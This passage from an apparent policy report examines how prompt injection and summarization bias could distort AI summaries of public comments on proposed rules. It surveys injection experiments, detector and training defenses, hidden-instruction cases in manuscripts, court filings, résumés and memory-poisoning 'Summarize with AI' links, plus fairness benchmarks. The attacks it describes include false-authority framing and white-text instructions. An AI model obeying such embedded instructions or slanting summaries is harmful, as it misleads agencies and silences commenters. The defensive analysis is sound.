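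The five rhetorical styles seem to include both false claims, such as false statistics, and instructions, such as direct orders, but the wording of the texts blurs the distinction. The texts that Gudiño and colleagues classify as false authority invoke experts or institutions, but they also include an instruction about what the consensus statement should conclude. Their success rate therefore reflects the combined effect of both. To learn how far a false claim alone can shift a summary, researchers would have to remove the instruction, then give the same opinions to human summarizers to see whether they were fooled too. Direct orders had a higher success rate, which suggests that the instructions caused most of the effect but doesn't prove it.

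Injections are harder to identify in public comments because comments are full of commands. People tell the agency to withdraw the rule, extend the deadline or disregard the industry's cost figures, and they are entitled to. One of the detectors in the revised study looks for imperative grammar and classes a text as an injection if it finds more than one such phrase, so it would flag a large share of any docket. The distinction depends on whom the command addresses and what it asks for. "Disregard the industry's figures" is an argument when a commenter makes it to the agency, and the summary should report it. If the model obeys it and leaves out the industry's figures, the comment has worked as an injection, even though its author may never have thought about AI. Gudiño and colleagues similarly note that participants in their own setting might manipulate the model without meaning to.

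A filter that removes everything suspicious would therefore be a poor remedy for misleading comments. The commenter with the invented survey may also have a sound point about monthly testing, and the agency would lose that point along with the false figure.

### What the defenses fixed

In the first version of the study, the researchers trained Llama on pairs of statements, one written from clean opinions and one from attacked opinions, to prefer the clean one. The success rate of fake completions against a policy fell from 46% to 19%. The rate for override attacks fell much less, from 26% to 20% when they supported the policy and from 29% to 21% when they criticized it. The same training hardly helped GPT-4.1 Nano, where attack success rates ended between 26% and 28%.

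The revision combines three measures. First, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, an open model from OpenAI, checks each opinion separately against a written policy on manipulation. If it finds a violation, the software replaces the whole opinion with a deletion notice. Next, the software converts each remaining opinion into a stance and a few bullet points of reasons, so that the summarizing model never sees the original wording. Finally, the researchers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train Llama to list every participant's stance, count the stances, and write a statement that follows the majority.

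| Defense, tested on Llama 3.1 8B | Statements whose label changed |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector alone | 47.7% |
| Detector and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, structured opinions and training to count | 20.2% |
| Training to prefer clean statements, with added security methods | 46–47% |
| A calculator tool in place of the training to count | 29.6% |

The second row is odd because nearly half of the statements still changed, even though the detector caught 99.3% of the injected texts and flagged none of the genuine opinions. With so few injected texts left, most of the remaining errors must have another cause. The most likely is that Llama is bad at identifying the majority opinion, which would also explain why teaching it to count produced the biggest improvement in the table. The 57.9% in the first row therefore overstates the damage done by injection alone.

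Deleting an opinion changes the count. If three people support a policy and two oppose it, deleting one supporter's opinion because it contains an injected instruction leaves two on each side. The researchers adjust for this by recalculating the majority without the deleted person. An agency would have to decide whether to exclude an entire comment that contains six pages of argument and one manipulative sentence.

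The full defense also changed the label of about 15% of statements when there was no attack. The researchers acknowledge that the bullet points can lose nuance or introduce claims the participant never made, and that attackers can study a published detector and write text that evades it. The detector made no errors on genuine opinions, but it might in a real docket, because its policy forbids participants to mention AI or prompts, and people commenting on a rule about AI would probably do so.

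Training the model to follow the majority was the most effective part of this defense, but it is the part an agency could use least. It teaches the model to weigh opinions by number, which the law on comments doesn't require. In the ammonia docket, such a model might correctly report that most of the commenters oppose the rule, but nothing in this training would lead it to mention the engineer's warning.

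### Hidden text and long documents

The British opinions were short, visible texts. Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, tested instructions that a reader of a web page wouldn't see. They built about 280 simple pages, such as product reviews, news articles and privacy policies. Half were clean, and the other half were copies with an instruction hidden in the page's code or in transparent text. Two open models, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemma 9B, summarized each page in a paragraph, using both its full code and its visible text.

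The researchers read the summaries and judged that the hidden instruction had succeeded on 41 of 140 pages with Llama (29%) and on 22 with Gemma (16%). All the successes came from four of the eight ways they used to hide the instruction. In the example they describe, the instruction changed only the style, and Llama summarized a page of customer reviews in the voice of a pirate. Any reader would notice that, but a missing complaint would be much harder to catch. The success rate for instructions to leave out a complaint could be higher or lower.

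Verma and Yadav also measured how similar the summaries of the clean and altered pages were in meaning. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, the average was 0.70 for Llama and 0.69 for Gemma, although Llama had followed the hidden instruction nearly twice as often. An agency therefore couldn't rely on this measure to find manipulated summaries. The researchers don't report how much two summaries of the same clean page differ, so it isn't clear how far below normal 0.70 is.

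Few comments are web pages, although attachments can also hide text. A docket more closely resembles a long document with several authors. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, tested injection in four kinds of long input, including email threads. The model had to summarize a thread containing replies, forwarded messages and quoted text, and the attack succeeded if the summary included a link chosen by the attacker. Familiar types of attack succeeded at most 3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. But when the injected text claimed to come from someone in authority, such as an IT administrator, the attack succeeded in 69% of threads with GPT-4o and 68% with GPT-4.1.

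The false authority in the British experiment comes from citing experts on the policy, while here the attacker claims to be in charge of the task. People also fall for such messages, and much email fraud relies on this. But a person summarizing public comments would find it strange for the agency's own IT department to send instructions through the comment portal.

The defenses worked less well on long inputs. Three that had cut the attack success rate to 1% or less on older tests with short inputs left it between 45% and 91% on long ones, averaged over the four tasks. Detectors also did badly on the email threads. Meta's Prompt Guard missed 98% of the attacked threads, and its successor flagged 95% of the clean ones. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard did far better in the British experiment, perhaps because it is a larger model that reasons about each text, or because it read one short opinion at a time.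 An agency can also check comments one at a time, but some run to hundreds of pages.

Prompt injection may affect summaries of public comments more than the tags models assign to them. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested models that read computer security logs and reports that injection affected summaries much more than classifications, usually by making the model omit or play down evidence of an attack. Security logs differ from public comments, but omissions are also the errors that agency reviewers are least likely to catch.

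### Results for newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old. Developers now train their models to resist injection, and some publish the results. The figures below for Anthropic's Claude models come from VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was in use in the summer of 2026, comes from Liu and colleagues.

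| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, first attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
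| Claude Opus 5 | Same Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 | Four tasks with long documents | 61% |

Resistance to injection has improved. Two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, scored 2.6% and 2.8% on the Gray Swan test, and the LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that their successors improved further. However, The Decoder reports that OpenAI thinks injection may never be fully solved.

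Every attack on Opus 4.6 failed in a coding environment, but most succeeded in a graphical interface when the attacker could keep trying. About a fifth of the attacks in the graphical interface still hadn't succeeded after 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, practically all would have succeeded by then, so some attacks seem to fail however often someone repeats them. A commenter normally can't see the agency's summary and try again, so the 17.8% first-attempt rate is a closer guide to the risk from public comments.

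GPT-5.6 shows a similar split. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a low failure rate when the attack comes directly from the user and a higher one when it arrives through tools or outside content. Public comments are outside content. The 61% in the table is also for text injected into documents. The rate was 8% when the documents contained no injection, because a model sometimes does what the attacker wants even without one. The 61% comes from a different test than the 2.0% for Opus 5, with different attacks and a different definition of success, so the two figures can't be used to rank the companies' models.

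None of these figures measures whether a model will slant a summary of opinions. Anthropic reports its injection tests under "agentic safety", alongside tests of misuse for hacking and influence operations. Tests of agents mostly check whether the model takes an action it shouldn't, such as sending data to a stranger. A model could pass all of them and still give too much weight to a comment whose author tells it which arguments are important. An agency could test for this fairly cheaply by repeating the British experiment with the model it plans to use.

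The older results are still partly relevant because agencies don't always use the best models. The models in the Transportation Department's fuel-economy prototype, for example, were about as small as most of those in the revised British study. The models that did badly in these tests were small open ones, which are attractive to agencies that want to keep data on their own computers.

### From five opinions to a docket

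The injected text was one of five opinions in the first experiment, whereas the comment addressed to AI systems in the ammonia docket is one of 804. A second experiment suggests that an injected text's influence does not shrink in proportion to its share of the input. Gudiño and colleagues repeated their test with statements that Swiss parliamentary candidates had submitted to a voting-advice website, putting 5 to 40 opinions into each input. The attacks changed the label in 20% to 26% of cases, and a single injected text remained effective among more than 30 opinions.

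The ammonia docket's 804 comments far exceed the 40 opinions in the largest Swiss inputs, but software that summarizes 40 texts at a time would split the docket into 21 batches. A successful injection would then slant one batch summary but not the other 20. The revised study suggests summarizing in stages like this to contain attacks. If comments are assigned to batches at random, the engineer's letter has about a one-in-20 chance of sharing a batch with the manipulative comment. The experiments don't cover the next stage, in which the model summarizes the batch summaries. By then the slanted text looks like the agency's own work and doesn't identify the comment that slanted it.

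In many dockets, most commenters are also on one side. Going by the British results, that should make the overall stance harder to change. But agencies usually summarize by theme, and individual themes may be much more evenly divided.

The largest difference is that the British and Swiss tests count an attack only if the statement changes between agreement, disagreement and ambiguity, while for an agency a missing argument can matter more than a wrong overall stance. An injected text could lead the model to leave the freezer problem out of a summary that still gets the overall stance right, and the classifier would record no change.

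Human review is also easier in experiments. A reviewer checking a statement based on five opinions can read them all in a couple of minutes and would notice one that contained instructions to a language model, but a reviewer with 804 texts may never open the one with the instructions.

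## Hidden instructions found in papers, court filings and web pages

Outside experiments, people have hidden instructions for AI models in research papers, court filings, résumés and the buttons on company websites. No case involving a US rulemaking docket seems to be public. The known cases show who hides instructions and how they are discovered, but rarely whether the instructions worked.

### Research manuscripts

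Some researchers who review papers for journals and conferences use chatbots to help. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that authors were hiding text for these chatbots in manuscripts on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, often before publication. The text was in white or tiny type, which a person overlooks but software extracts like any other text. The authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, according to Search Engine Journal.

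In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2026) searched arXiv for phrases from the known prompts and found 18 manuscripts, one more than Nikkei had found. Ten of the hidden texts were instructions to give a positive review, three were instructions to recommend acceptance, and two combined both. The other three gave an outline for the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Many of the texts were identical, and Lin takes this as a sign that authors copied them from one another.

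The same search on four other preprint sites and a search of published papers on Google Scholar both found nothing. But a search for known phrases misses instructions worded differently, authors can delete the text before they publish, and conference submissions are mostly private. Lin therefore treats the 18 found in public copies as a minimum.

One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the hidden text as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI even though many journals forbid it. Lin doesn't accept this defense, because all 18 texts asked for something that would help the author. An author who only wanted to catch such reviewers could have asked for something useless, such as a review of a different paper. Lin allows that some authors may have copied the text without thinking much about it, and calls the practice "questionable" rather than outright misconduct.

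The rules for reviewers vary. Lin found in July 2025 that the publisher Elsevier banned AI from peer review, while Springer Nature allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave every paper for its 2026 conference an AI-generated review, without a score, alongside the human ones. Unlike authors who submit there, who know that a model will read their paper, people who comment on an EPA rule know only that one may read their comment.

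### Whether hidden prompts change a review

Lin cites a December 2024 paper by Ye and colleagues in which injected text raised the scores in AI-written reviews from 5.34 to 7.99. If the scores were on the ten-point scale common at AI conferences, that is roughly the difference between a borderline paper and a clear acceptance. The reviews agreed with the injected content up to 90% of the time.

In Lin's own trial, however, the hidden prompts had no effect. When Lin asked the model for a negative review or critical comments, it provided them.

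These results conflict less than they seem to, because Lin had asked for the opposite of the hidden instruction and the model followed Lin's request. A reviewer who asks only for a review leaves the tone open, so less in the prompt contradicts the hidden text. Lin also notes that more elaborate injections work better than plain sentences like those in most of the 18 manuscripts.

An injection can also look weak because the model would have accepted most papers anyway. Suppose hidden text turns half of a model's rejections into acceptances. A model that would have accepted 40 out of 100 papers now accepts 70, while one that would have accepted 94 now accepts 97. The second model's acceptance rate rises by only three percentage points, even though the injection reversed the same share of its rejections. A small change is therefore poor evidence of resistance unless the model would otherwise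 have rejected many papers.

Lin also reports that hidden instructions succeeded 98.6% of the time across models, and over 94% of the time after people tried to paraphrase the result. The paraphrasing suggests that these figures come from research on catching reviewers who use AI, where success means that a planted marker appears in the review. A model can insert a marker without reviewing the paper more favorably, so these figures probably shouldn't be compared with the change in scores.

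A summarizer doesn't usually score comments, so a request for a positive review has no exact equivalent in a docket. The three manuscripts with an outline are closer to the risk in a docket, because the outline listed which points the model should stress and which it should play down. Based on Lin's trial, a summarizer might be harder to sway if the agency has told it to list every objection than if the agency has only asked for a summary, but one informal trial on reviews isn't enough to establish that.

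### Court filings

In *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, Judge Schlegel described reading about hidden text in academia and wondering whether litigants would try the same thing on courts that summarize filings with AI. Schlegel called the question a thought exercise and hoped it would prove unnecessary.

In May 2026, a labor court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, fined a worker's lawyers about R$84,250, a tenth of the value of the claim, for white text in their petition. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* describes the text as an instruction to any AI to contest the petition only superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. It was probably meant to sabotage the other side's reply, but it had no effect because the defendant never replied. The court ruled that filing the text was itself the offense, whether or not a model ever read it.

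More cases followed. In one, a São Paulo civil court ordered a lawyer to explain hidden instructions in a petition, according to *Prompt injection em petições judiciais* (2026) by the Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros, a lawyers' institute. Brazil's Supreme Court had its first case in September, as Macia reported in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (2026). The lawyer admitted the tactic and said he had acted out of anguish. Justice Cristiano Zanin denied using AI for his votes. The fine this time was R$5,000, according to Pontes (2026) in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*.

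In November, another high court, the Superior Court of Justice, found hidden commands in at least 40 filings, as Bonin reported in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (2026). This is the best sign so far that the Brazilian cases aren't isolated stunts, although a minimum count doesn't show what share of filings contain hidden commands.

The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees most of Brazil's courts, had already told the courts in June that the risk was no longer hypothetical. Its *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026) points out that a summary can look impartial even when a hidden instruction has distorted it. It adds that human review may become a formality where caseloads are high, unless staff can trace what the model wrote back to its sources. An agency with a large docket faces the same risk.

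*Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* was apparently the first US decision to punish an injection aimed at a court, according to Bush and Gray's *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (2026). The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, had sued over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. In July 2026 they filed documents in a Connecticut court that contained instructions, in white three-point type, for any AI reading them to agree with the filing. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that someone at the court noticed the pages had more white space than the plaintiff's other filings.

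The plaintiff's hidden text had no effect on any ruling because the court doesn't use AI to review filings. The plaintiff called it an "audit" to find out whether anyone was reading the filings, some of which the court had rejected with the single word "denied". After the court warned the plaintiff about concealed text, they hid more, which they described as jokes. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the ruling at length. Judge Walter Spader compared the hidden text to a private message to the judge that the other side can't see or answer. He noted that the plaintiff could have addressed any AI in text that everyone could read. He let the lawsuit continue but required the plaintiff to file on paper.

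The audit defense has the same weakness as the one about lazy reviewers, because a person can test whether a model reads a document without telling the model to agree with it. But people who comment on proposed rules may well share the suspicion behind both defenses.

404 Media uploaded one of the plaintiff's motions to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, and ChatGPT ruled against the motion. When the reporters asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it. This is mildly reassuring about current models, but it was a single attempt, with no comparison to a copy of the motion without the injection. A model's account of its own reasoning is also weak evidence, especially when the question reveals what to look for.

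### Résumés and "Summarize with AI" buttons

Job applicants have used the same trick on software that screens résumés. Search Engine Journal cites a May 2026 study of 196,682 résumés, about 1% of which contained hidden injections. Most of these apparently gave no explicit instruction, and hidden text that only adds keywords isn't prompt injection in the strict sense. If only explicit instructions count, the rate would be below one résumé in 200. At that rate, the 804 distinct texts in the invented ammonia docket would include at most about four with a hidden command. However, most commenters have much less at stake than someone applying for a job.

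Companies have used injection for marketing. Many websites now have a button that opens the visitor's AI assistant and asks it to summarize the page. In *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?* (2026), Microsoft's security researchers report that they spent 60 days examining links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 different prompts in which 31 companies also told the assistant to remember them as a trusted source or to recommend them in later conversations. Many assistants now store facts about their users between conversations, so one click could affect answers weeks later.

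All 31 were real businesses, including one that sells security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that add such buttons to a website. The makers advertise these tools as a way to get AI assistants to mention a company more often. Microsoft gives no overall success rate for the prompts, but their effect varied between assistants and over time. It could no longer reproduce several earlier problems in its own assistant, Copilot.

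Unlike an injected comment, the Microsoft cases put the instruction in the link rather than in the page that the assistant summarizes, so it reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it. A model trained to ignore instructions inside documents might still follow it. Agency software that feeds comments to a model doesn't click on such links. But some staff experiment with ordinary chatbots, and a chatbot that has stored a company as a trusted source might give that company's comment too much weight. Microsoft's findings suggest this is possible in principle, but there is no public example of it.

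### Rulemaking dockets

English-language news coverage doesn't seem to include a documented injection in a US rulemaking docket. Injections in other countries' government consultations are harder to rule out because reports might appear only in the local language, as most reports about Brazil's courts did.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. The known cases came to light because journalists searched arXiv and a person in Connecticut noticed white space on a page. In court, the other side also has a reason to read every filing closely, but no single opponent has a reason to read all 10,000 comments in a docket that way. Software that extracts the text of an attachment discards the layout, including the suspicious white space. But extraction also makes white text look like any other text, so an employee who reads the extracted version would see the instruction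 immediately.

Nobody seems to have published a search of public comments for hidden instructions, though it would be fairly easy to do. Conference submissions are mostly private, but agencies post most comments online, and researchers have already collected tens of millions of them. Running Lin's search on such a collection would find only familiar phrases and would miss comments whose attachments the software couldn't read, but even a count of zero would be better evidence than the current lack of reports.

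Companies that comment on proposed rules also have a motive to hide instructions, since a company can lose far more from a rule than a researcher loses from a rejected paper. Microsoft's findings show that ordinary businesses will use prompt injection when the tools are free and the practice is seen as marketing. A trade association that hides instructions in its comment leaves the evidence in a public file under its own name, and its lawyers risk their reputations, but an anonymous commenter risks very little. Neither can easily find out whether the attempt worked.

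The biggest difference between peer review and public comments is the size of the input. A reviewer's chatbot usually reads one paper, and the hidden text concerns that paper. A public comment is one of many, which should make an attack harder, although a single injected text still had an effect among more than 30 opinions in the Swiss experiment. Making the model exaggerate the importance of one comment takes less influence than reversing the overall stance, and is closer to what the researchers who hid instructions in their manuscripts wanted.

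Journalists, advocacy groups and researchers can also download the comments and summarize them with language models. A comment containing hidden instructions could therefore mislead the public about what a docket contains, even if agency staff read every word themselves.

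## Benchmarks of whose opinions a summary leaves out

A summary can leave out an argument even when no one has tampered with the comments. Researchers measure such omissions with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of texts and scoring rules for comparing models. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced one of the most detailed, DeliberationBank, which uses opinions on public questions such as tariffs and tipping rather than comments on proposed rules.

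### How DeliberationBank scores a summary

The researchers chose ten questions. Five have two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five are open, such as how AI has changed people's lives. For each question, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion, which makes 3,000 opinions. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions.

Another 4,500 people rated the summaries, with six raters per summary. Raters first wrote their own opinion on the question, then scored the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their view, how informative and how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. None of the raters had written any of the opinions the models summarized, so a low rating could mean that the model had left out a view like the rater's, or that nobody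 in the sample had expressed one.

People can't rate every summary from the viewpoint of every participant, so the researchers trained a small language model to predict the ratings. This judge model takes the question, one opinion and one summary, and outputs four scores between 0 and 1. One of them, the representativeness score, measures how well the summary captures that person's opinion. Because the comparisons between summaries use a wider scale, from −1 to 7, the researchers converted each rating r to (r + 1) / 8. On the five-point scale for rating a single summary, the lowest rating becomes 0.25, the highest becomes 0.75, and each point is worth 0.125.

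The judge then scored summaries by 18 models against every opinion that had gone into them. Averaged over all four scores, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini came first with 0.622 and the smallest model, Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, came last with 0.550. Scores rose as the researchers increased the input from 10 opinions to about 100, then leveled off up to the maximum of 300. The researchers see this plateau as a sign that models can't make use of much larger inputs. That is a little harsh, since a summary of 300 opinions has to cover three times as many people's views as a summary of 100 and scores about the same. But a steady average doesn't show whether the summary includes an argument that only one of the 300 people made.

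### Two meanings of "minority opinion"

To find out whether the models served some people worse than others, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions. One was whether the Trump administration's tariffs would have a positive or negative effect, and the other was how AI had changed people's lives. They then measured the gap between two averages:

Gap = average representativeness score of all other opinions − average score of minority opinions

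They identified minority opinions in two ways. One was to ask participants whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. Those who answered yes counted as the minority, and those who answered no or weren't sure did not.

The other way was statistical. Software turned each opinion into a list of 384 numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together. It grouped the tariff opinions by stance and the AI opinions into eight topics, then looked for isolated texts within each group. It measured isolation with the local outlier factor, which compares the crowding around an opinion's 20 nearest neighbors with the crowding around the opinion itself. A value well above 1 means that few others wrote anything similar. Taking the most isolated tenth of each stance group gave 108 unusual opinions on tariffs. Because the software compares people on the same side,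 it finds unusual reasons for a position rather than unpopular positions.

The two methods picked out different people. One person who said they held a minority opinion was unsure what tariffs would do and wanted more data, but many others wrote the same thing. The statistical method picked out someone who thought tariffs were restarting useful conversations about race, and someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha. Neither thought their opinion was unusual.

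On both questions, fewer than 10% of the people in at least one group were in both. The study gives an "intersection rate" of 1.8% for tariffs. If that is a share of all 1,000 participants, 18 people were in both groups, and about 110 had declared themselves a minority. Two unrelated groups of that size would share about 12 people by chance, so having an unusual reason was only weakly related to declaring oneself a minority.

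The statistical definition is closer to a minority argument in a docket. In the invented ammonia docket, thousands of people favor leak detectors, but only the refrigeration engineer raises the freezer problem. The software might still not pick out her letter, because it gives each text a single position based on its overall content and would probably place hers among the other letters about costs.

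### How large the gaps are

The last column of this table converts the gaps to points on the raters' five-point scale.

| Minority group | Question | Gap | In rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared | Tariffs | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.64 |
| Self-declared | AI in daily life | About 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Statistically unusual | Tariffs | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Statistically unusual | AI in daily life | 0.04 | 0.32 |
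| Statistically unusual | All ten questions, 300 opinions each | 0.036 | 0.29 |
| Chosen at random | Control | 0.001 to 0.002 | About 0.01 |

As a control, the researchers drew groups at random in the same proportion as the unusual opinions. The gap almost disappeared for these groups, so group size doesn't explain it. All 18 models had a gap of between 0.031 and 0.040 on the ten questions.

An overall score barely registers a loss of this size. Suppose that 950 out of 1,000 opinions score 0.62 and the other 50, which belong to a minority, score 0.54. The average is

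(950 × 0.62 + 50 × 0.54) / 1,000 = 0.616

The minority has lost almost two-thirds of a rating point, but the average is only 0.004 lower than if everyone had scored 0.62. That difference is about the same as the study's margin of error for most models' overall scores, so an agency that chose its summarizer by overall score could pick one that served minorities noticeably worse.

The gap of 0.03 is an average, and two different patterns could produce it. The summaries may have reflected each of the 108 unusual tariff opinions slightly less well than the rest, which would do an agency little harm. Or they may have reflected 99 of them just as well as the rest, at 0.62, and missed the other nine completely, at 0.25. In that case, any of the nine could be an opinion that the agency has to answer.

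Some of this loss is intended, since a summary has to leave things out. A policymaker reading about AI in daily life probably doesn't need the remark about kombucha, and a model that gave every odd remark equal space would produce a list almost as long as the input. The score can't distinguish a remark that nobody needs from an objection that would change the policy.

### How far to trust the judge

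The judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings, where 1 would mean that both ranked the summaries identically. This is moderate, but much higher than the 0.20 for the best general-purpose model that the researchers tried as a judge without giving it examples. Some disagreement is unavoidable because only one person rated each item, and two people with the same opinion may rate a summary differently.

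Random errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of opinions, so a moderate correlation is enough to detect a gap between groups, but systematic errors remain. The judge learned from 3,600 rated examples, few of which can have come from people with very unusual opinions, and it may give such opinions low scores whatever the summary contains. The random control wouldn't reveal this, because a random group consists mostly of ordinary opinions. Models as different as GPT-5 and Qwen3-0.6B also have nearly the same gap, which is slightly suspicious. They may all favor common points, but a fault in the judge they share would produce the same pattern. Asking people with unusual opinions to rate the summaries would help to distinguish between these explanations.

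The judge also did worse on unfamiliar subjects. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, its correlation with human ratings of representativeness fell from 0.47 to 0.20. An agency couldn't rely on it to check a summary of comments on ammonia detectors without first collecting new human ratings on that subject.

The researchers asked the models for "an overall summary of the comments", with percentages in place of any counts, so the gaps show what models do by default. A model told to list every distinct argument might do better. The 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such an instruction more reliably. But model size made little difference to the gap, so an agency shouldn't assume that a newer model will close it without that instruction.

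### Speakers who disappear from parliamentary summaries

DeliberationBank measures whether a summary reflects a view like yours, whoever expressed it. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) instead measures whether a summary reports what each named speaker said. Five models summarized 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates held in 2005 and 2006.

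The usual ways of scoring summaries would have missed the problem, as the paper's toy debate shows. John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls it a waste of money, and Ringo wants pastries instead. BERTScore, a common measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, gives a faithful summary 0.79. A summary that omits Ringo gets 0.71, while an accurate paraphrase that includes all three gets only 0.62. An agency that relied on this measure would therefore choose the summary that omits Ringo over the accurate paraphrase.

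The researchers therefore scored each speaker separately:

1. A model summarizes the debate.
2. A second model reads only the summary and extracts whatever it attributes to a given speaker.
3. Software compares the extract with the original speech.

If the second model finds nothing to extract, the summary has dropped the speaker. Three experts checked this step for 30 speakers and judged 96% of the extractions correct. In the toy debate, the summary that omits Ringo now scores 0.51, below the paraphrase at 0.56.

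When a model read the whole debate at once, speaking order had a large effect. Anthropic's Claude models favored people who spoke early. Two small models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3, favored those who spoke last and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 showed the weakest effect.

Language had a smaller effect. Summaries were less faithful to speeches in languages with less text online, such as those with few Wikipedia articles. This was true even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, so the researchers suspect the translations had already lost something. The software that compares texts is also less reliable in these languages, which makes this finding weaker than the one about speaking order.

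The Claude models also included more of what speakers from left-of-center parties said, though they didn't misreport speakers from other parties more often. Phi-4 showed the same pattern, but only after the researchers reduced the effect of speaking order, which had been hiding the pattern.

Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" had no significant effect on the order problem. Summarizing in stages worked better. The model first summarized each speech separately under fixed headings, including issue, position, argument and proposal. It then merged the results under each heading and wrote the final summary from the merged results. This evened out the treatment of early, middle and late speakers in all five models, although the earliest speakers did somewhat worse than before with GPT-5 and the Claude models. Summarizing in stages did not remove the differences between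 languages and parties.

The DeliberationBank researchers also tested whether the order of opinions mattered, using two models and up to 1,000 opinions, and found no effect. The two results are compatible because when dozens of people make the same point, a model that neglects the middle of its input will still find the point elsewhere. An argument that appears only once can be missed entirely, so the engineer's warning is more like a parliamentary speech than a typical opinion about tariffs. If her letter is in the middle of the input and the model neglects that part, the summary could omit the freezer problem without changing DeliberationBank's averages.

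An agency could have the model summarize each comment separately before merging the summaries, as the researchers did with speeches. But the debates had only about 25 speeches each. In a docket with 804 texts, the model could still leave out the engineer's point when it merges hundreds of summaries.

### Measures based on groups

Other researchers decide in advance which groups a summary should cover. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) uses two measures of coverage. Equal Coverage checks whether a summary is equally likely to cover documents from each social group. Coverage Parity checks whether the same groups are repeatedly underrepresented across summaries.

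Both would be useful for comments because different groups raise different concerns. Spangher and colleagues found that about 39% of comments from labor unions were mainly about safety, compared with 2% of those from industry. A summary that neglected unions would also lose much of the argument about safety. But the engineer doesn't belong to a neglected group, and a summary could represent engineers and warehouse companies very well while leaving out her point.

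Coverage can also rise when a summary hides disagreement. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) measures whether each faction of a party recognizes its own view in a statement, and warns that blending the views can produce such a statement. For example, "Commenters want reliable testing" would cover both the engineer and the 300 people in Campaign E who object to monthly tests, but the agency would not learn from it that the test can't work in some freezers.

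Some measures come from voting theory. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) audits the questions put to experts in public deliberations, including questions that language models wrote to summarize what participants asked. It uses a standard called justified representation, which applies when n people share k places on a list. In any group of at least n/k people who all want the same thing, at least one person must get something they want. By this standard, a ten-point summary of the 804 texts in the ammonia docket would have to include any argument shared by at least 81 of them. Campaign E would easily qualify. The engineer's argument, which nobody else made, would be guaranteed a place only in a summary with 804 points.

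*Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) uses a related method to find imbalances in a summary. Each summary statement has a notional price, which is shared among the participants who agree with it. In one version of the method, people who had written about urban planning paid an average of 0.27 and those who had written about education paid 0.29, but those who had written about transit paid 0.12 because the summary gave transit too little space. Staff can use these figures to spot a neglected topic, but a topic with a single comment would hardly affect them.

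Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, argues that no formal framework existed for checking whether AI summaries of consultations represent the participants, and proposes one. He points out that existing checks look at the quality of the output, such as whether the model has made something up, so a summary can pass them and still leave people out.

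Other work tries to correct the imbalance before the model writes anything. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) notes that models give too much weight to majority views when nobody controls the mix of opinions they receive. Its method classifies the opinions and passes on only a small, balanced selection. This would stop Campaign E from filling the input with 300 versions of one complaint. But it could also remove the engineer's letter, if the classifier files it under costs and the software picks a different letter for that category.

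Another approach has the model work out how common each opinion is before summarizing. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), this can help larger models cover minority opinions but is less dependable with smaller models, which do poorly at the counting.

### Why no benchmark measures the loss of significant comments

Under all of these measures, a summary is fair if it reflects people or groups in the right proportions. But an agency is legally required to respond to a significant comment however few people made it. A summary could reflect 803 of the 804 texts perfectly and still cause the agency to overlook the one objection that would change the rule. If the engineer's letter scored 0.25 and every other text scored 0.62, the average would be less than 0.0005 below 0.62, a difference smaller than the gap between randomly chosen groups.

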